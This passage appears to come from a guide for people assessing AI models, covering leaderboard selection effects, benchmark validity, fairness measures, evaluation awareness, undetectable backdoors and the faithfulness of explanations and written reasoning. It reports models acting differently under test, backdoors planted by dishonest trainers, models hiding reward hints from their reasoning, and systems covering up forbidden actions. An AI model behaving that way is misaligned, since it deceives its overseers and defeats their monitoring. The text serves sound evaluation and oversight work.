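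Chance alone could produce that gap. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10, so two identical models will often differ by 17 points. Selection can also inflate scores. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, an advantage that a developer with a single entry would not have.

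In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* used an arbitrary spread of scores. The objection is fair, and the paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

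New votes remove the effect of luck, but a developer can still gain from repeated testing. If the versions really differ, the developer can pick the one Arena's voters like best, and it will keep its lead there without necessarily being better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

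The rules have since changed but still permit private testing. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from votes collected before release stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that publishes a score shortly before the model's release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested.

An assessor who receives one excellent result should ask how many versions the developer tested and what the others scored. If nobody kept a record, the assessor can still ask the developer to name one version and then test it on new cases. Someone other than the developer should choose those cases and report the result whatever it is.

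### Scores that measure something else

A test can be fresh and complete and still not measure the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the reviewers' judgements were not very stable.

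When a mathematics exam bans calculators, for example, the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. BBQ is a popular test for social bias, but the ranking by its accuracy score was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's "fairness" score by improving its reasoning, without changing how it treats people. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

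Correlations with other bias tests can't show what a test measures, because those other tests also disagree among themselves, but they do give an assessor a reason to examine the test's questions. It is usually safer to directly measure the decision that matters, as with the CVs that differed only in the applicant's name.

### Two measures of fairness that cannot both be equal

People can also agree on the data and still reach opposite conclusions. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged its secrecy. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a flag.

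| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS, Northpointe's program for flagging defendants likely to reoffend, was biased, though both calculated correctly. ProPublica called it biased because black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe called it fair because roughly six in ten flagged defendants in each group were rearrested.

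Chouldechova proved in 2017 that the two standards conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, m the share of those people that the program misses, and v the share of flags that turn out to be correct. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, so the share of people who receive a flag among those not rearrested is

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same v and m but different values of p, they must have different values of f, unless the program makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and the police rearrest 500 people in the first and 250 in the second. In each group, the program flags 60 per cent of the rearrested people, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. In the first group it makes 300 correct flags and 200 wrong ones, so it flags 40 per cent of the 500 people who were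 not rearrested. In the second it makes 150 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so it flags 13 per cent of the 750 who were not rearrested. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

A better algorithm can reduce all the errors, but it can't remove the conflict between fairness measures unless its predictions are nearly perfect. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results may therefore be able to report whichever one looks equal across groups. A claim of fairness that rests on one measure is a warning sign, and the assessor can ask for the full table of outcomes for each group.

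The choice of measure should depend on who an error would harm. Someone who could be kept in jail because of a flag has the most reason to care about the false positive rate, f, while a judge who reads the score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. For the credit model, the equivalent of f is the refusal rate among people who would have repaid. A bank can estimate that rate only if it approves a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

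Another problem is that the COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, that difference affects every percentage in the table, and choosing a different measure will not remove it.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model that can tell a test from real use might also behave differently in tests, even if nobody programmed it to.

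Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

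Other researchers looked inside the models instead of asking them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal values of each of the six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 15 models, this internal distinction was clearer in larger models.

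These results measure whether models recognise tests, and a model that recognises one may still behave as usual. Some of the apparent recognition may also reflect writing style. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Anthropic's models looked more like real use to every judge, and that the choice of writer explained 11 per cent of the variation in judgements of real transcripts. But they also cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering their internal signals for test recognition. The problem is therefore more than hypothetical, although these experiments don't show how far off any particular test result is.

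An assessor can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic reported that such remarks became more common during the training of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, rising from 20 to 80 per cent. Their absence proves little, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. It is more useful to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in a sample of real conversations, with private details removed. If the model refuses similar harmful requests more often in the test, the result is probably too favourable.

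If the test applications are real, a credit model that receives only 20 facts about each applicant can't distinguish the test from ordinary use. But the developer's server might identify the assessor's account and send its queries to a different model. If the bank agrees, an assessor with black-box access should therefore submit some cases through the same channel as ordinary customers and compare the answers from the two channels.

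### Behaviour that queries cannot find

The remedies so far depend on a tester being able to find the fault by looking in the right place. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a tester can look there and still miss it. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's decisions. It can then charge applicants to learn which slight change to their application, such as adding a few pence to the loan amount, will guarantee approval.

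According to the theorem, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version of any classifier such that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. This is true even if testers can query both versions as often as their computing power allows. The backdoored version will therefore pass every practical accuracy test that the original passes.

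The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also assumes a dishonest trainer, so it gives no reason to think that honest training produces such backdoors by accident. The general result covers only testers with black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that even someone who inspects the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor, but only for certain simple training methods and under further cryptographic assumptions.

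The limit is narrower for some other ways of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can change only the training examples' labels cannot hide a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic strength.

A formal proof would give some protection where testing can't. Suppose the assessor has the weights and uses a verifier to try to prove that no tiny change to a particular refused application would lead to approval. If a backdoor makes that claim false, a sound verifier can't prove it, and will probably time out without finding the change. An assessor who accepts only completed proofs would not be deceived, but might have to reject many models that have no backdoor and are simply too large to verify.

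The bank could also reduce the risk by supplying the random numbers for training itself and requiring the company to prove that it ran the agreed procedure. This is expensive, and it does not work well if the bank is paying for the company's expertise in designing that procedure. Randomised smoothing can also disrupt a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are, because the noise must be strong enough to stop the backdoor working without making the model useless for honest applicants.

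Monitoring may reveal a backdoor, but only once someone uses it. If the company sells approvals to people the bank would otherwise refuse, more of the approved borrowers are likely to default. The bank may notice the rise, but only after it has made the loans.

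## Explaining a decision in terms a person can follow

A refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision, which error rates can't provide because they summarise many. The explanation has to answer at least one of three questions from Doshi-Velez and colleagues: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. Each method of explanation suits some of these questions better than others.

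A toy credit model can show this. It scores applicants on only two facts, whether they have a high income and whether their repayment record is clean, and approves anyone who scores at least 50.

| Applicant has | Score | Decision | Smallest change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | Refused | Gaining both |
| High income only | 30 | Refused | Gaining a clean record |
| Clean record only | 20 | Refused | Gaining a high income |
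| Both | 60 | Approved | Losing either one |

Income alone adds 20 points to the starting score of 10, and a clean record alone adds 10. Together they add 50, so 20 of those points come from the combination. The methods disagree mainly because they treat those 20 points differently.

### Dividing the score between the factors

Suppose the approved applicant asks which fact mattered more. One could start from a score of 10, add the two facts one at a time and note how much each raises it, but the answer depends on the order. If income comes first, it adds 20 and the record then adds 30. If the record comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 40. A fact's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders. Income gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 and the record gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20, which together account for the 50 points between 10 and 60.

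The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. With n factors, the credit for factor i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ (score just after i joins − score just before),

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The main argument for this rule is that no other satisfies four conditions at once. The credits must add up to the whole difference in score, interchangeable factors must get equal credit, and a factor that never affects the score must get none. The fourth condition is that if one score is the sum of two others, its credits must be the sums of theirs. That one is mathematically convenient, but it is harder to defend as a matter of fairness.

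Calculating each factor's contribution exactly requires a score for every combination of factors, or about a million scores for a model with 20 factors. Software such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore often relies on sampling or on shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

The model also needs a value for any fact that has not yet "joined". The toy example uses a low income and a poor record. A common alternative is to average over other applicants, which can change the answer. At a bank where every applicant has a high income, averaging would give income no credit, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. An assessor who receives Shapley values should ask whom the developer compared the applicant with.

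### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For the approved applicant, losing either the income or the clean record would have meant refusal, because the score would have dropped to 20 or 30.

The Shapley values don't contain this information, because they divide up the score without taking the pass mark into account. They credit income with 30 points and the record with 20, but the applicant needed both equally to get the loan. Subtracting a credit from the score also doesn't show what the applicant would have scored without that fact. Taking away the record's 20 points leaves 40, but an applicant with a high income and a poor record scores 30. If the bank lowered its pass mark to 25, the Shapley values would stay the same, but the counterfactuals would change, because only the loss of the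 income would then lead to refusal.

The counterfactual also omits the relative weight of the two facts. It shows that losing either the income or the record would change the decision, but not that losing the income would take away 40 points and losing the record only 30.

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. A program can search for an altered application that gets the other answer and is as close as possible to the original. One attraction is that the search needs only black-box access to the model. The explanation is also short, and the applicant can sometimes act on it.

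However, someone has to decide what "close" means. A program can't compare £1,000 of extra income with one fewer missed payment until a person sets an exchange rate between them, and different rates produce different advice. With 20 facts there may be dozens of ways to reverse a refusal, so a company can choose which to disclose. Some are useless because they require changes the applicant can't make, such as being ten years older by next month. Others may fail in practice because several facts change together, as they did for the applicant with the better-paid job.

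Comparing two applicants means doing the same calculations for both. If two people with high incomes score 60 and 30, the 30-point difference comes from the first person's clean record. But a clean record adds only 10 points for someone without a high income. Whether this is inconsistent treatment depends on whether high and low earners count as similar, and the bank would have to defend its answer.

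### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Mittelstadt distinguishes global explanations, which cover a whole model, from local ones, which cover one output or a small region of inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, produces local explanations. It makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula is a local surrogate model, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

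The toy model has only four possible applications. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula (by least squares) is

5 + 30 × income + 20 × record,

where each fact is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If almost all the weight goes to the approved application and the two that differ from it in one fact, the formula approaches

−10 + 40 × income + 30 × record.

The second formula is almost exact for the approved applicant and those two neighbours, but it predicts −10 for someone with neither fact, whose actual score is 10. Both formulas are correct results of the method. A user of LIME can therefore raise or lower the apparent importance of income by changing how quickly the weights fall off with distance, so an assessor should ask for that setting and the size of the errors.

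LIME needs only black-box access to a model and also works on images. It divides a photograph into patches, hides various combinations of them, and finds which patches affect the model's answer most. The classifier that may have told wolves from huskies by the snow comes from the paper that introduced LIME.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black-box models and use models they can read. A separate explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the reader can't tell which. In the toy example, the rule "approve applicants with a high income and a clean record" reproduces every decision, and a refused applicant can check it without help.

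Rudin called it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data consists of meaningful facts, such as age or income. For example, on the COMPAS data from Broward County, a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS itself. The list predicted rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. Readers may find these rules unfair, especially the one that depends on sex, but they can see what to object to.

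Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, also argue that modern methods can find short rule sets and decision trees about as accurate as black boxes. They add that the most common models for financial risk scoring are already sparse additive ones, in which each fact contributes points separately. The first LIME formula above would be such a model. Its scores are 5, 35, 25 and 55, each wrong by five points, but every decision stays the same. A bank that uses the score only to approve or refuse applications would lose nothing by switching to this formula, but it might lose money if it also used the score to set interest rates.

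The claim is much less convincing for photographs, speech and ordinary text, where the input is not a short list of meaningful facts and large neural networks do far better. Size also matters because, as Mittelstadt notes, a person can take in a whole model only if it has few features and interactions. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be read only one path at a time.

An assessor can evaluate a particular credit model without taking sides in the general dispute. The developer can train a readable model on the same data, and the assessor can compare the accuracy of the two on new cases. If the difference is within the margin of error, the developer has no evidence that secrecy or complexity makes the model more accurate.

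Readable models can still produce unhelpful explanations. Zhong and colleagues require the reason a company gives to include at least one rule the model applied, but not all of them. The toy applicant with neither fact could be told that low income was the reason, find a better-paid job, and be refused again with a score of 30. The researchers would attach a notice that there may be other reasons, but a complete list would be more useful to an applicant.

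### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Any of the thousands of words in a language model's input might have mattered, so a short list of factors is harder to produce. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can serve as an explanation. A model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A sentence such as "the applicant missed three payments" can therefore influence the decision if the model writes it beforehand, but not if the model adds it afterwards. People have a similar weakness, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues call them "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions after the fact.

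Written reasoning is easy to store, and anyone can read it. Companies use it to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, one advanced model typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning behind its plans, to stop the agent before it does harm.

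But written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. In pre-release tests, AISI found that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when a model writes out its steps, they may differ from the ones that produced the answer, and checking this requires separate tests.

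### Tracing a language model's internal activity

Researchers with white-box access can look for the unwritten steps in a model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every input.

A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the output. In March 2025, researchers published such graphs for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered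 Sacramento. This was a counterfactual test that changed an intermediate step instead of the input. The researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This approach is unwieldy for long texts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before extracting features. In one turn, a model wrongly gave 95, instead of 88, as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model that compared the two sets preferred the averaged features as a full description of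 a turn 77 per cent of the time. But the averaged features lose details such as exact phrases, so they were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, succeeding 74 per cent of the time compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) work directly with a language model's neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a model with 35 billion parameters raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron they studied does. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. An explanation of one decision would still have to combine many such descriptions.

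### Translating internal activity into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that produces written explanations directly, using two further copies of a language model trained together. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. In one example, a model had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description showed that it had settled on "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line.

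Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this procedure directly rewards a true description. A description that repeated the text the model had just read might also allow a good reconstruction. In practice the descriptions mix useful information with inventions, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do but also included more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method kept the improvement in prediction and reduced the increase in unsupported details.

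Anthropic has already used the tool to investigate whether models recognise tests. For 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the tool's descriptions suggested that a Claude model thought it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In another experiment, researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Even with the tool, automated investigators found the motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without it.

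The tool seems much less suited to counterfactual questions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. They then tested whether descriptions of the model's activations could show this too. Their improvements to the tool helped with most other tasks but not with this one. They also cite a study in which several tools of this kind were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, an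 assessor who wants to know whether a fact was decisive should change that fact and run the model again, as with the credit model.

The tool also needs a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of word pieces for every activation it describes. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of up to 256 activations. This helped reveal long passages that the model had made up, but it blurred brief signals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear calculation per layer to list the concepts active there. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, though a list of concepts shows less about how they relate than a sentence would.

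Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from full reverse-engineering to nearer-term safety work, largely for practical reasons. Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. The team now focuses on tracing the causes of such behaviour and detecting misconduct that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use, built on tools that translate the models' activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

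Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions, instead of trusting any single claim, and seeks confirmation by other methods. An outside assessor should be at least as careful. All these internal tools need the model's activations, so an assessor with only black-box access has to rely on the developer to run them and report the results.

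## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

An assessor who receives an explanation needs to know whether it is faithful to the model and whether people make better decisions after reading it. These questions need separate tests, because readers may get no help from a faithful explanation and may be strongly persuaded by an invented one.

### Counting correct predictions

An assessor can test whether an explanation is faithful by using it to predict how the model will respond to altered inputs, then running the model on those inputs and counting the correct predictions. This requires only black-box access to the model.

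Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model refused the loan because their income was below £30,000. If that explanation is true, the model should refuse almost anyone with such an income. To test this, the assessor makes 200 copies of the application, keeping the income the same but replacing the other facts with those of other applicants. The model refuses 184 of the copies, or 92 per cent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the rule's precision, and uses "coverage" for the share of all applicants to whom the rule applies. The 92 per cent figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. If the model refuses 90 per cent of all applicants anyway, the rule hardly helps to predict its decisions.

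The assessor then makes 100 more copies, this time raising the income to various levels above £30,000 and changing nothing else. If low income was the whole reason, the model should approve them all. It approves 31, so the bank's explanation is incomplete at best.

The choice of copies affects the count. Mixing facts at random can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years at one employer, and the model's answer for such an impossible applicant is weak evidence about how it treats real ones. The copies should also be new, because LIME fits its formula to a set of altered inputs and will naturally do well on those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish between how well an explanation fits the data used to build it and how well it predicts new data. They also prefer explanations that are hard to adjust after a failure. An assessor can prevent such adjustments by writing down the predictions before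 running the model.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. People tend to judge these maps by eye, and a map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps that highlight the pixels most important to an image network's output. The researchers took trained networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Simpler maps,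 based on how strongly each pixel affects the output, did change.

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise which label went with which picture. They reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a test picture, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

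Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, so looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the map's signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost almost all relation to the original as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

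*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, disputes part of this by showing that the results depend on the task. It reports on networks trained on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On this task, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified tests. Failure on one task therefore doesn't show that a method fails on every task, but a developer who relies on saliency maps should still run the randomisation test on the model in question. The test requires white-box access and very little work.

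Explanations of classifiers trained on tabular data can have the same fault. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained one classifier on breast-cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. They found the two classifiers' SHAP explanations hard to tell apart.

### When two methods disagree

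In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One data scientist had received two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal.

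The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On the COMPAS data, which has only seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when ranking large patches of each image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But the correlation was 0.001 for two methods that rank single pixels.

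Conflicting explanations can both be correct, because Shapley values and LIME's coefficients measure different things, as the toy credit model showed. But people need to know which one answers their question, and few do. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A simple way to settle the dispute about the bankruptcy is to delete it from the application and run the model again.

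### An impossibility theorem and its answers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods cannot reliably answer even such simple questions. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate parts, one for each fact, each fact's credit depends only on its own part.

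In a simple example of the difficulty, two models score applicants on income alone, and the comparison group has equal numbers of people who earn £20,000 and £60,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 30 | 70 |
| £38,000 | 58 | 62 |
| £40,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| £42,000 | 62 | 58 |
| £60,000 | 70 | 30 |

The comparison group's average score is 50 under both models, so a complete method credits the applicant's income with 60 − 50 = 10 points in both cases. If the pass mark is 61, a raise of £2,000 would get the applicant the loan from model A but not from model B. Nobody can tell from those 10 points which model the bank uses.

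The theorem extends this to any number of facts. Suppose that, for every model where the score rises with income, someone using a rule for reading credits correctly concludes this at least 80 per cent of the time. For some model where the score falls as income rises, they will also conclude at least 80 per cent of the time that it rises, and be wrong. So no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

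The proof assumes that the fact can vary around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes people outside that range, as it almost always does. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks are that flexible, but linear models are not, and the credits are reliable for linear models.

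The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, and trained networks might be better behaved than the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs that hardly mattered. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

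The researchers recommend querying the model directly. To find out how income affects the score, they would make 20 copies of the application, spread the incomes evenly over a range around the applicant's own, and compare the average score in the upper half with that in the lower half. This takes 20 queries and answers the question for that range.

Later work has mostly narrowed the problem rather than solving it. Günther and colleagues proved that if a model may be arbitrarily complex, common explanations of some of its decisions carry no information about its other decisions, no matter how many explanations are collected. This is true of SHAP, for example, when the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The explanations become informative once the developer limits the model's complexity and discloses the limit.

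For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that with £10,000 more income they would have scored 60, where the pass mark is 50. If the score can change sharply with small differences in income, someone with £11,000 more could still be refused. If the bank also guarantees that £1,000 of income never changes the score by more than 2 points, then any raise between £5,000 and £15,000 would be enough, all else being equal. This guarantee is a Lipschitz bound, which a developer can sometimes prove, and it makes the explanation usable. But an informative explanation may still omit what the applicant needs to know, and the results cover only tables of facts, not text.

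Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question these conditions because they consider such axioms often too restrictive. They instead define credits for the simplest possible models and extend the definition to more complex ones. The theorem would not apply to a method that gave up completeness or linearity, but someone would still have to test whether its credits predict anything.

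Correlated facts cause a different problem. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next a model that relies on the ratio. A faithful ranking of the facts by importance must then differ between the two models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove this and report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that no method can be both complete and linear, but their proof does not depend on it.

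A bank's stated reason for a refusal could therefore depend on the random numbers used to train its model. Caraker and colleagues would average the credits over at least 25 trained models and report a tie where their order is unstable. The result describes what models trained on that data usually rely on, rather than the one model that refused the applicant, so it suits someone studying the data better than someone disputing a decision.

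### When the explainer has an interest

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation available. A bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation the applicant can't use against it.

The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and it can choose between equally accurate models that yield different explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, none of which need be false. An examiner has no standard for calling the bank's choice wrong, because there is no agreed correct explanation of a complicated model. A developer can even build a biased model whose explanations make it look unbiased.

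An examiner could test the explanation, but Bordt and colleagues consider this largely redundant, because an examiner with enough access to test it by running the model could also check the decisions, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. They conclude that if society is unwilling to leave any discretion to a company that uses a black box, it should require models that people can read.

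The argument is strong for assessors, who should use their queries to test decisions first. It is weaker for applicants, who usually can't query the model and may have only the explanation. An assessor can also remove some of the bank's freedom by choosing the method, settings and comparison group in advance, like the pass mark in a performance test, though the bank would still control the shape of the model.

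### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

Researchers can test a language model's written reasoning by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

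Claude's unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, was on average longer than its faithful reasoning, so length and detail are no sign of honesty. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

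The test is better at showing what the reasoning leaves out than what it is useful for. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get the answer. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more complete on tasks the model can't do without it.

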